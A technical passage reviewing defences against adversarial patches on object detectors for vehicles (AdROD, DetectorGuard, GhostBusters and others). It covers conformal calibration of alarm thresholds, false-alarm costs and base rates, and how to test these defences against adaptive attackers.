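Shuffling helps only if the detectors have been trained on shuffled images. Varied weights alone lower the attack's success rate by 11.5 points and matching shuffles alone lower it by 23.0, but together they lower it by 53.3. With both, the patch has to work on detectors that differ in their weights and their input.

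Keeping every box lowers clean mAP by 13.8 points. A wrong box gets through even if only one of the ten detectors reports it, and shuffling also makes the detectors miss some real objects. Raising the confidence threshold would not solve this, since it would also discard signs partly hidden by a patch.

AdROD separates attacked signs from wrong boxes by measuring how much its ten detectors disagree. The detectors all score the same anchors, so AdROD can calculate the variance of the ten objectness scores at each anchor. A patch rarely fools every detector, so some might give an attacked sign a score of 0.8 and others 0.1. An ordinary wrong box, such as one around a red shop sign taken for a stop sign, tends to get similar scores from all ten.

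AdROD keeps a box if its confidence is at least 0.5, or if its anchor is among the Q anchors with the highest variance in the frame. Q is the uncertainty quota, normally 10. AdROD then removes overlapping boxes as usual, with a confidence threshold of 0.3, so a box with confidence between 0.3 and 0.5 can be kept only if its anchor is within the quota.

AdROD then merges the result with the boxes that the original detector finds in the unshuffled image. This recovers real objects that the shuffling hid. If boxes from the two sources overlap with an IoU of at least 0.6 and have the same label, AdROD keeps the original detector's box, which is usually more precise. If the labels differ and the generated detectors are more confident, it keeps their box. Otherwise it keeps both.

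Selection and merging together bring clean mAP back to 54.1 without weakening the defence. The remaining loss comes mostly from extra boxes, since precision fell from 66.6% to 64.6% and recall only from 51.5% to 50.8%. Because of the merging step, AdROD also keeps almost any false object that the original detector reports. Wu and colleagues designed it only for hiding attacks, and it does not protect against phantoms.

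### The settings that control the trade

The number of detectors, K, matters most. Wu and colleagues tried values from 2 to 30 and found that more detectors lowered the attack success rate, with little gain beyond 10. More detectors also slightly lowered clean mAP, because each one can add wrong boxes. The running time grows almost in proportion to K. With ten detectors, AdROD takes 13.1 times as long as the original YOLO. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, the speed falls from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second.

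Raising Q has a similar but weaker effect, so it suits fine adjustment. The quota applies to the whole frame, so several attacked pedestrians would have to share the ten places. Wu and colleagues' test images each contained one attacked object.

Raising the confidence cut above 0.5 would make more decisions depend on the quota. Lowering it to 0.3 would bring back the rule of keeping every box, along with most of that rule's wrong boxes. Wu and colleagues chose 0.5 from the scores of stop signs under the SysAdv attack, where wrong boxes rarely scored above that. An operator with a different detector would need to repeat the measurement.

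### Starting the detectors only when an object vanishes

Running ten extra detectors on every frame wastes computation when there is no attack. AdROD's second mode normally runs only the original detector and a tracker, a Kalman filter that predicts each object's position and size in the next frame. An object that drives away or passes behind a lorry usually shrinks before it disappears. If an object disappears without shrinking, AdROD puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the original detector finds it again within a waiting window, AdROD treats the gap as an ordinary miss. Otherwise it starts the generated detectors.

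It runs them one at a time and stops once it has recovered every watched object. It accepts only boxes that match a predicted position, so it rejects wrong boxes elsewhere in the image. There is no clean mAP for this mode because COCO's photographs are unrelated to one another and can't be used to test a tracker.

Wu and colleagues varied the window in a test with a printed patch on a stop sign:

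| Waiting window | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3% |
| 3 frames | 5.8% |
| 5 frames | 7.9% |

A window of one frame blocks the most attacks, but it also starts the ensemble almost every time the original detector momentarily misses the sign. A window of five frames avoids more of these needless activations but leaves the sign undetected for longer. Wu and colleagues chose three frames. They don't report how often each setting starts the ensemble without an attack, so the table shows only how well each setting blocks attacks.

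A needless activation wastes computing time, most of all when the vanished object was a false detection, because there is nothing to recover. AdROD then runs all ten detectors on every frame, which takes about 13 times the normal running time, until it stops trying to recover the object and issues a warning. This warning is the system's only alarm, and it can mean either a successful attack or a false activation. If objects often flicker in and out of view, this mode could slow the car's perception just when the scene is difficult, so a car with little spare computing power may need a longer window.

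### AdROD against other defences

Wu and colleagues compared the continuous mode with other defences on the same YOLO detector. The table shows clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, running time relative to that of the undefended detector, and the attack success rate for five of their ten digital attacks. "JPEG" compresses the image to disturb the patch. "Adversarial training" used patches on stop signs only. The smooth patch is a version of SysAdv without sharp colour changes.

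| Defence | Clean mAP | Time | Stop sign, SysAdv | Stop sign, smooth | Person, square | Traffic light, wide | Car, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 1 | 72.8% | 37.5% | 58.7% | 72.9% | 91.3% |
| JPEG | 53.7 | 6.7 | 75.1% | 36.0% | 56.7% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| LGS | 47.2 | 1.1 | 52.1% | 41.4% | 29.8% | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| SAC | 55.8 | 5.6 | 72.8% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 64.4% |
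| Jedi | – | – | 65.5% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 54.7% | 88.2% |
| ObjectSeeker | 55.7 | 96.6 | 65.1% | 28.7% | 33.6% | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training | 53.9 | 1 | 19.0% | 9.3% | 64.6% | 48.3% | 61.4% |
| AdROD | 54.1 | 13.1 | 19.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 20.2% | 24.7% |

Attacks had the lowest or second-lowest success rate against AdROD in all ten tests. SAC reduced performance on clean images less than AdROD did, and it did better on traffic lights, where the patches were square and noisy like those it had learned to find. It had no effect on stop signs, presumably because its network did not mark the patches there. LGS made detection worse under the smooth patch.

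Adversarial training can harden a detector against only a narrow range of attacks. It was the best defence for the stop signs it had trained on and added no running time, but it made people with square patches harder to detect than they were with no defence. Its clean mAP was 0.2 points lower than AdROD's. It may still be the better choice for a camera that has to protect one known type of object on a slow computer.

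Wu and colleagues also tested AdROD on stop signs covered with semi-transparent patterns instead of solid patches. It did better than every other defence at opacities up to 30%, but above that, the pattern distorted the sign so much that all the detectors struggled.

### AdROD with Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN's proposal stage discards low-scoring boxes early, so two generated detectors may return boxes for different places and need to be compared differently. Wu and colleagues read the objectness scores directly from the proposal stage and fill in a low-scoring box wherever one detector has no match. The generated corrections apply to the convolutional layers in the backbone, in the part that combines features of different scales, and in the proposal stage, and to the linear layers in the second stage.

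They used a light backbone, MobileNetV3, and tested against the printed SysAdv patch:

| Version | Detectors (K) | Attack success rate | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 63.5% | 25.2 |
| Continuous mode | 2 | 9.0% | 22.3 |
| Continuous mode | 3 | 9.8% | 22.2 |
| Continuous mode | 4 | 9.0% | 22.2 |
| Tracking mode | 2 | 13.7% | – |
| Tracking mode | 3 | 12.2% | – |
| Tracking mode | 4 | 7.1% | – |

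Two generated detectors were enough for the continuous mode, far fewer than YOLO's ten. The tracking mode did best with four, probably because the tracker indicates where the sign should be and each extra detector is another chance to detect the sign there.

Wu and colleagues describe the loss in clean mAP as modest. Faster R-CNN lost about 3 points, compared with 2.1 for YOLO, but it started from only 25.2, so it lost roughly 12% of its clean mAP, three times YOLO's relative loss. A stronger backbone might lose less, but they report Faster R-CNN results for only this one.

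## Setting the threshold

Most of these defences have at least one setting that trades blocked attacks against false alarms, and the published value suits the images it was tuned on. DetectorGuard needed a different threshold T for each of three datasets, and AdROD's confidence cutoff is based on stop signs under a single attack. Hand tuning is normal for alarm systems, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), a study of tampering with pedestrian-flow sensors. An operator can instead calculate a threshold from clean recordings and know roughly how many false alarms to expect.

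### From clean scores to a threshold

The calculation works for any defence that gives each case a score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. A case can be an object, an image or a whole stretch of driving. There are five steps:

1. Record clean scenes where the system will run, with the same camera, detector and settings, and save the defence's score for each case.
2. Divide the recordings into a calibration set and a test set, keeping each drive in one set. Neither set may overlap the defence's training data.
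3. Decide how many false alarms an hour are tolerable, and convert that number into a false alarm rate α per case.
4. Sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The defence raises an alarm when a score is above it.
5. Measure the false alarm rate on the test set and the true positive rate on attacks, and report both, along with n.

With 999 clean scores and an α of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score, which leaves nine above it. This is a conformal method, which uses held-out data to attach an error rate to any model's scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses the same method to detect outliers and shows that a new clean case then raises an alarm with probability at most α. This limit holds however poor the score is, but a poor score catches few attacks.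 Step 5 therefore needs attacked images, although setting the threshold does not.

The guarantee requires the clean cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next clean score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. If the threshold is the highest of n clean scores, the next one exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), or one in 1,000 for 999 scores. This is the lowest false alarm rate that n scores can guarantee. An operator who wants one false alarm in 100,000 clean cases therefore needs at least 99,999 clean scores, because with fewer the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list.

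A defence usually gives unusually low scores to the clean images it was trained on, so a threshold calculated from them would be too low for new scenes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes the same point about calibrating a less compute-intensive substitute for a robustness certificate.

Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, set thresholds in a similar way for attacks that add false points to LiDAR data or a bright spot to a camera image. The defence compares two depth maps of the same scene, one from the LiDAR and one from a pair of cameras, and scores the scene by the share of pixels on which they disagree. Zhang chose a false alarm rate, set the threshold so that this proportion of clean scenes scored above it, and then measured detection. The average detection rate was 99.46% at a false alarm rate of 0%, 99.89% at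 1% and 99.91% at 5%. Raising the false alarm rate from 0% to 5% therefore improved detection by less than half a percentage point, too little to justify false alarms on one scene in twenty in a car. The 0% applies only to the scenes used to set the threshold. If Zhang used all 1,000 clean scenes for this, about one new clean scene in 1,000 would exceed the threshold on average.

### What zero false alarms proves

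The rate of 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, but a real operator has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that this kind of guarantee can fail systematically for a large share of users, those with "unlucky" calibration sets. They offer adjusted thresholds whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, but these thresholds sometimes detect fewer outliers.

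*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives a formula for the size of the risk. If cases are independent, the true false alarm rate of a threshold set by step 4 follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution across calibration sets, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 scores and an α of 1%, about 95% of calibration sets give a true rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 9,999 scores, the range is 0.8% to 1.2%.

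When the threshold is the highest of n clean scores (l = 1), the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds f is (1 − f)ⁿ. The true rate is above 1/(n + 1) for more than a third of such thresholds, and above about 3/n for one in twenty.

The same expression shows what a test without false alarms can prove. If the true rate is f, then n independent clean cases produce no false alarm with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the f that makes this probability 5%:

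f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). A single false alarm raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

GhostBusters had no false alarms at its tuned threshold on a test set of 5,108 images, some of which were phantoms. Even if all of them had been real signs, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3/5,108, or 0.06% per sign image. If half were real signs, it could be 0.12%. Tuning the threshold on the test images does not invalidate this limit, because a threshold set at the highest of n clean scores has the same 3/n limit.

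A bigger problem is that many of the images are probably neighbouring video frames of the same sign. If the test set contained only 300 different signs, and all images of a sign scored alike, the bound would be nearer 3/300, or 1%.

By the same rule, showing that the false-alarm rate is below f takes about 3/f independent clean cases without a false alarm. For a rate per hour, the cases are hours, so an operator who promises less than one false alarm in 1,000 hours needs about 3,000 hours of clean driving without one.

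### From a rate to alarms an hour

A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour, so DetectorGuard's 1.4% false alarm rate on road scenes would mean about 1,000 falsely flagged images. If these came in runs of ten on average, there would be about 100 runs an hour, or one every 36 seconds.

A false alarm rate per object gives a different number. Suppose a car passes 100 signs an hour and each stays in view for three seconds. A module that checks every sign in every frame, at 20 frames per second, makes 6,000 checks an hour. A false alarm rate of 0.06% per check then produces about 3.6 wrong rejections an hour.

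Setting the threshold from a tolerable number of alarms can lead to using too little clean video. Suppose an operator accepts one false episode in ten hours, and episodes last ten frames. That allows one flagged frame in 72,000, and by the formula 71,999 clean frames are enough to set the threshold. Those frames make up one hour of video, which is too short to show what happens once in ten hours. They also share the same road, light and weather, so they are not exchangeable with frames from other days.

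The solution is to treat a whole stretch of operation as one case. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this for a monitor that detects robot failures. It calibrates on complete runs and limits the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a patch defence for robots that act on camera images. The defence masks different parts of the image and accepts an action only if it stays nearly the same whichever second mask is added. An episode's score is the largest disagreement at any moment in it, and the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest score of n clean episodes. The defence uses a separate set of clean episodes to measure how much each pair of masks normally changes the action. With a smaller α, it rejects fewer clean episodes but accepts larger disagreements, so the guarantee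 against patches is looser.

For a car, an operator could cut clean recordings into ten-minute segments and keep only the highest score in each. Collecting 999 segments takes 166.5 hours. If the threshold is set at the highest of their scores, on average one new segment in 1,000 will contain a false alarm, or about one every 167 hours. But a single odd frame can set the threshold so high that many attacks get through. That frame is worth examining, since it may reveal a fault in the defence that is easier to fix than to tolerate.

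### How many alarms are real

Even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. With π as the base rate, TPR as the true positive rate and FAR as the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FAR)

If one check in a million involves an attack, a defense with a true positive rate of 99.4% and a false alarm rate of 0.06% per check (the upper bound for GhostBusters) would raise about one true alarm and 600 false ones per million checks. About one alarm in 600 would be real, or about one in 60 if the actual false alarm rate were ten times lower. Catching every attack instead of 99.4% would barely change these fractions.

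*The First Positive* (2022) works through a similar case for a medical test. The condition affects one person in 250,000, and the test has produced no false positives in 13,000 people. Taking that record to mean a false positive rate of zero would make every positive result correct, but if the rate is actually one in 13,000, only 4.9% are correct. If the test's sensitivity is also lowered to 90%, that falls only to 4.5%.

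For half of the alarms to be real in the driving example, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million checks. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three million independent clean checks. The base rate of attacks also varies by location. Where one check in 1,000 is an attack, 62% of the same module's alarms would be real at the same 0.06% false alarm rate. A defence that would be a nuisance in a car may therefore be useful for a fixed camera at an entrance where people have reason to evade detection.

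### Weighing the two errors

A mostly false stream of alarms can still be worthwhile if each one does little harm and each missed attack does a lot. With C_miss as the cost of a missed attack and C_false as the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per check is

π · (1 − TPR) · C_miss + (1 − π) · FAR · C_false

The cost is lowest where the slope of the ROC curve is

((1 − π) / π) · (C_false / C_miss)

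Where the curve is steeper than this, a lower threshold still gains enough attacks to justify its false alarms. Where it is flatter, the threshold is already too low. If no part of the curve is steep enough, the cheapest policy is never to raise an alarm. The defence as a whole beats having none only if

FAR < (π / (1 − π)) · TPR · (C_miss / C_false)

If a module rejects signs, and ignoring a real stop sign does ten times as much harm as stopping for a phantom one, the slope is about 10 million at one attack per million checks. At the GhostBusters figures above, the module would prevent one needless stop per million checks and ignore 600 real signs. To do more good than harm, it would need a false alarm rate below about one in ten million, which no feasible test could demonstrate. Changing the response to an alarm helps more than adjusting the threshold. If the car slowed down and showed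 the doubtful sign to the driver, a false alarm might do only a hundredth of the harm of a needless stop. The false alarm rate would then need to be below 0.01%, which a test on about 30,000 independent clean signs could confirm.

Suppose a defence alerts the driver to hidden pedestrians, and a missed attack is as bad as 10,000 needless alerts. With the same base rate, the slope is only about 100, so a much lower threshold makes sense. The woodpecker of Feng and colleagues caught about 80% of attacks and flagged 1.4% of clean images. Over a million images, one of them attacked, the expected harm without a defence equals 10,000 needless alerts. With the woodpecker it equals 16,000, of which 2,000 come from missed attacks and 14,000 from false alarms. If it still caught 80% of attacks, the defence would be worthwhile at a false alarm rate below 0.8%. The driver would hear a run of flagged frames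 as one alert, so a real calculation should count episodes for both attacks and false alarms.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive an equivalent rule for the detector's own boxes. They let the user choose λ, the number of wrong boxes worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If p is the probability that a box is real, keeping it costs an expected 1 − p and dropping it costs λp, so the detector should keep the box if

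p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ at 10, the rule keeps any box whose probability p of being real is at least 9.1%. This works only if p is accurate, and a raw confidence score often isn't. A separate model, trained on 21,831 labelled road images, therefore estimates p.

They also show that choosing a threshold by F1 implicitly sets λ to 2/F1 − 1, where F1 is the best achievable score. The combined canary and woodpecker had an F1 of 0.964. If that is the best they can reach, tuning them for F1 treats a missed attack as only 1.07 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio hardly anyone responsible for a car would choose.

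The base rate is the weak point of the expected-cost rule, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten and attackers can change it. Attackers can also strike when a miss does the most harm, so C_miss should describe a bad case rather than an average one. An operator who can't justify any estimate can set a limit on false alarms and accept the resulting true positive rate, then use the cost formula to find the base rate that limit implies.

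### Requiring several frames to agree

Acting only after several flagged frames in a row could reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a rate of 1.4% per frame would fall to 0.014³, or about three in a million, for three frames in a row.

Errors in real frames are not independent, because a shadow that resembles a hidden pedestrian in one frame usually still does in the next. This table compares independent errors with a simple model of persistent ones, in which 90% of wrongly flagged frames are followed by another wrongly flagged frame. Both cases assume 20 frames a second and a false alarm rate of 1.4% per frame. The distance is for a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour.

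| Flagged frames required in a row | False episodes an hour, independent frames | False episodes an hour, persistent errors | Added delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 994 | 101 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.2 | 82 | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 5 | 0.00004 | 66 | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 10 | effectively none | 39 | 0.45 s | 13.5 m |

Requiring three frames to agree removes only a fifth of false episodes when errors persist, though it would cut them by a factor of about 5,000 if errors were independent. The 90% figure is invented, and the true one has to come from continuous clean video of the place where the detector will be used. Agreement helps most against brief flickers and least against a poster or statue that fools the defence for as long as it is in view.

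The delays in the table assume that the defence flags an attack in every frame. If it flags only 80% of attacked frames, independently, it takes about five frames on average to get three flagged in a row, but about 42 frames, or two seconds, to get ten. A rule that requires three flagged frames out of any five tolerates some missed frames. Under the same assumption, it catches an attack in 94% of five-frame windows, with a delay of at most 0.2 seconds. Any such rule can miss short attacks. The phantom sign that lasted 125 milliseconds would appear in only two or three frames at this speed, so a rule that requires five flagged frames in a row could never flag it.

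The segment method can calibrate an agreement rule without assuming that errors in different frames are independent. For a rule that requires three frames in a row, the operator takes the lowest score in every group of three consecutive frames and keeps the highest of these values in each segment. Xiang and Mittal expect that using several frames would make DetectorGuard more robust, and they suggest running it on only some frames to save computation and reduce false alerts, but they tested only single images. Checking one frame in five would cut the number of flagged frames by 80%, but would cut the number of false-alarm episodes much less if errors persist from frame to frame.

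### Changes in light, weather and place

A threshold is valid only for conditions like those in the calibration set. Taylor and colleagues set confidence thresholds for a YOLOv8 detector, intended to limit misses to 20% of objects. The detector missed 25.1% in fog with a single threshold for all kinds of bad weather, and 28% to 36% at night with a threshold set on clear days. Misses like these also cause false alerts in DetectorGuard.

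Their thresholds come from the first step of SeqCRC, the method in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), which limits the expected share of missed objects but not the number of wrong boxes. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within 20%, but at night they let through 43 to 117 wrong boxes per image. In their review of conformal methods for detectors, Taylor and colleagues found only one study that reports how many wrong detections come with its guarantee. In that study, of lung scans, the number ranged from 2.25 per scan on nodules that at least three readers had marked to 118 on the set with the least agreement.

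An operator who has promised a maximum rate in every condition needs a separate threshold for each, but one who wants the lowest total cost may not. When Taylor and colleagues fixed λ instead of the share of misses, the total cost with a separate threshold for each kind of weather was 0.98 to 1.03 times the cost with a single threshold, so separate thresholds gave no benefit.

A single threshold can keep the overall false alarm rate low while producing many more false alarms in some conditions. If 10% of driving is at night and the overall rate is 0.1%, the rate could be zero by day and 1% at night. The operator can run the five steps separately for day and night, but each group then needs its own clean scores, and n may be small for the rarer group. The system must be able to recognise which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could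 not pick out fog. A higher threshold at night also gives attackers a better chance of success then.

For gradual changes, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests giving recent scores more weight, either with a sliding window or by multiplying each score's weight by 0.99 for every newer one. But adapting faster raises the lowest false alarm rate the method can support. With the factor of 0.99, the weights of all past scores add up to at most 99, and the formula adds 1 for the new case, so the rate can't go below 1%. With a sliding window of K scores, it can't go below 1/(K + 1). A defence that needs one false alarm in 100,000 cases therefore can't use this method to adapt to the last half-hour of driving.

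Another weakness of updating from live data is that some of the "clean" scores may come from attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that hidden outliers in the calibration set make the method too conservative, so it later catches fewer of them. A threshold set at the highest score is especially vulnerable, because one unnoticed patch in the recordings could raise it to that patch's own score, and similar patches would then pass. Someone should therefore check the highest-scoring calibration cases before accepting the threshold and remove only actual attacks, since removing clean cases with high scores would make the false alarm rate look lower than it is.

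*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), a particle physics paper, sets alarm thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate on clean blocks of data. It measures the rate again on clean blocks recorded weeks later, because exchangeability over that time is only an assumption. Since blocks from one run resemble each other, it calculates margins of error by resampling whole runs. It also compares detectors at thresholds reset to give exactly 1% on the later data, so that a detector doesn't seem better at catching attacks only because its false alarm rate has risen. A vehicle operator could run the same checks on clean drives from each season, resampling whole drives.

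## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A threshold set on clean recordings fixes the false alarm rate for scenes like the recorded ones. The true positive rate depends on which attacks the tester chose. Most published tests use patches optimised against an undefended detector. Those patches were not optimised to evade a defence, so the tests give little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who tries to evade it.

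Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image-classifier defences whose inventors had reported robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the defence. They broke six completely and one partially, with attacks inside the limits each defence was supposed to withstand. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. Most of the attacks in both studies were faint changes to a whole image, so their success rates are weak evidence about patches, but the same mistakes are easy to make when testing against them.

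Testing against an attacker who knows the defence is worthwhile even if real attackers rarely go to so much trouble. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that few people have a financial reason to attack self-driving cars. But anyone who buys a car can study its software, and an attacker would probably have to do this only once, because other cars of the same model are likely to run the same version.

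Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A new random choice for every frame meets both conditions, but network weights shared by a whole fleet do not. Feng and colleagues follow this rule when they test their defensive patches, which they call canaries and woodpeckers. The attacker has the code, the data and all the patches, and the only thing the attacker doesn't know is which patches the defender picks at random.

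### The test in five steps

1. State the attacker's aim, knowledge and limits, including the size and position of the patch.
2. Make getting past the defence part of the attacker's objective, and attack the complete system, including any step that fills in erased areas or merges boxes.
3. Vary the effort: the patch size, the number of optimisation steps and the starting pattern.
4. Report the result of the most successful attack.
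5. Report the false alarm rate on clean images at the same decision threshold.

The third step also shows whether the attack works. Its success rate should rise with patch size until it reaches 100%, because a patch that covers a whole pedestrian has to hide them. If the rate levels off at 60%, the attack is probably faulty. Doubling the number of optimisation steps should not change the success rate. If it does, the attack stopped too early.

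For the fourth step, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image and then averaging over the images. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, with no image in common, an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds on 80. A printed patch has to work throughout a vehicle's approach to a sign, so road tests should choose the best attack per site, not per frame.

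One defence that Athalye and colleagues studied, which flags attacked images using a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, shows why the fifth step is necessary. An adaptive attack on this statistic had failed completely, which looked like strong evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues then used attacks that ignored the statistic and made the classifier very confident in its wrong answer. At a threshold that flagged 2% of clean images, the defence flagged only 3% of these attacked images, which is hardly better than flagging images at random.

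An outside tester needs the defence's code and trained weights. Carlini and colleagues recall that, in the study of nine defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. An operator should therefore ask for the code and weights before buying a product.

### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

Most patch attacks follow gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. A defence can make these gradients useless without making the detector harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation and describe three causes. A step in the defence may have no usable gradient, random choices may change the gradient on every run, or a long chain of computation may make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. An attacker can work around each of these, for example by replacing a step that has no usable gradient with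 a smooth approximation, or by averaging the gradient over many random runs.

They also list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on their size still fail sometimes.
- Random search succeeds where gradients fail.
- A larger limit doesn't increase success.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still not be robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that many researchers treat the list as a complete test, although some defences that add random noise obfuscate gradients without showing the signs.

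An attack that uses no gradients is a useful extra check. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe one for object detectors that needs only the output scores. By their strict definition of success, it suppressed 77.5% of detections with patches that covered a median of 8.3% of the area. But Carlini and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomised models, so if such an attack fails against a randomised defence, that is little evidence that the defence is robust.

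### The adaptive tests on APDE

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the nine empirical defences in their benchmark. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they reused the attacks that each defence's developers had tested it against. They designed new attacks for the other four. The attacks on Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard also optimised against the defence's output, the attack on LGS produced smoother patches, and the attack on PAD made each patch resemble its surroundings in content and texture.

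SAC and LGS were easy to bypass. PAD stayed fairly robust, Zmask and Jedi resisted well, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. Each result is relative to the defence's own earlier performance. DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi had the three lowest averages in the ordinary test, so their small losses don't make them a better choice than NutNet.

The result for SAC conflicts with the one its inventors reported, in which an adaptive attack did little more damage than ordinary patches. Zheng and colleagues used the same kind of attack, but they placed a patch on every person and used other detectors and patch sizes, which may explain the difference. Results against adaptive attacks can therefore depend on the test conditions as much as results against ordinary patches do.

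Zmask looks for abnormally strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for high entropy. Zheng and colleagues argue that these defences held up because a patch without those properties is also worse at hiding a person. If so, the robustness is real, because an attacker who evades the defence ends up with a weaker attack.

PAD relies on the large segmentation model SAM, which makes gradients hard to use, and DIFFender's diffusion model is random. Both properties are reasons to be suspicious of these defences, since Athalye and colleagues defeated others that had them. The closest precedent is PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and described an attack on the whole system as impractical, because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues approximated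 the gradients and cut the accuracy to 9%.

PAD's resistance could still be partly real. A patch that has to match its surroundings can use fewer patterns, which may weaken it, much as low entropy weakens a patch made to evade Jedi. But the attack on PAD never optimised against PAD's own output, so it did not test the complete defence, and PAD's robustness to an informed attacker remains unproven. A gradient-free attack could test it. At PAD's speed of 32 seconds per image, 10,000 trial images would take about 90 hours, which is slow for a researcher with 11 detectors to test but feasible for a determined attacker.

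### GhostBusters and what a projector can do

GhostBusters checks signs with four networks, so an attacker has to manipulate several kinds of evidence at once. Its designers tested it against eight published white-box attacks. On average, the four networks together were more accurate under attack than any single network, by more than 50%.

The margin supports the committee design, but accuracy combines phantoms accepted as real with real signs rejected as phantoms, so it doesn't show how many phantoms would pass at the threshold that gave no false alarms on the test images. A fair comparison for an operator would use the true positive rate at that threshold, before and after an attack on the sign detector and the whole committee together.

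Attacks of this kind normally change the pixels of a digital image directly, and a projector has much less control:

- It can only add light, and the wall's texture shows through the picture.
- Sunlight drowns the projection, and headlights wash out its fine detail.
- The attacker doesn't control how the flat picture shifts between frames as the car moves.

So a pattern that works in a digital file may fail on a wall. GhostBusters' designers argue from these limits that if an attacker fools one network, another will catch the attack.

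That argument is weaker than a measurement because the attacker can choose where to project. On a smooth wall beside a junction, the surface and context networks both have less evidence that a sign is fake, and depth is weak evidence for signs in any case. Digital tests leave out the choice of site. A complete test would include digital attacks, which show what happens when the attacker controls every pixel, and real projections at the sites an attacker would pick.

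### AdROD with everything known except the random numbers

Wu and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker nearly complete knowledge of AdROD, the defence that generates ten new detectors for every frame. The attacker knows how AdROD draws its random numbers, but not the numbers for the current frame. This restriction is fair under the rule for secrets.

In the first test, the attacker optimised a stop sign patch against the original detector and a set of generated ones, hoping it would also work on the detectors AdROD generates later. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (the share of frames with the sign missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced) against the undefended detector, then against AdROD.

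| What the attacker has | Two generated detectors | Ten generated detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector and old generated weights | 62.5%, 24.1% | 32.6%, 18.4% |
| Original detector and the generator | 62.1%, 25.7% | 22.2%, 15.3% |
| All of these | 62.8%, 24.5% | 23.4%, 16.9% |

Without adaptation, the rates were 72.8% and 19.5%. The worst adaptive result against AdROD was 25.7%, which is 6.2 points above the 19.5% rate. This is a good result for a defence and is better documented than most.

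The right-hand column suggests that a stronger attack may exist. Optimising against ten detectors should represent AdROD's randomness better than optimising against two, yet it produced weaker patches. Wu and colleagues conclude that one patch can't easily fool so many detectors. But the ten-detector patches also failed against the original detector about three times out of four, and AdROD keeps nearly every box that the original detector reports, so most of their failures against AdROD weren't caused by its random detectors. In the second row, the patch beat AdROD in 15.3% of frames and the original detector in 22.2%, so AdROD recovered only about a third of the signs that the original detector missed, compared with almost three quarters without adaptation. Some of these signs may have been hard to see even without a patch, but the pattern suggests that an attacker who balanced the two aims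 better could exceed 25.7%.

Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing a defence's random numbers and confirming that the attack then succeeds. Feng and colleagues did this in effect when they attacked a canary in a fixed position and usually got past it. The two AdROD tests don't include this check. If a patch optimised against a fixed set of ten detectors also failed, the tester would know that the optimisation was at fault.

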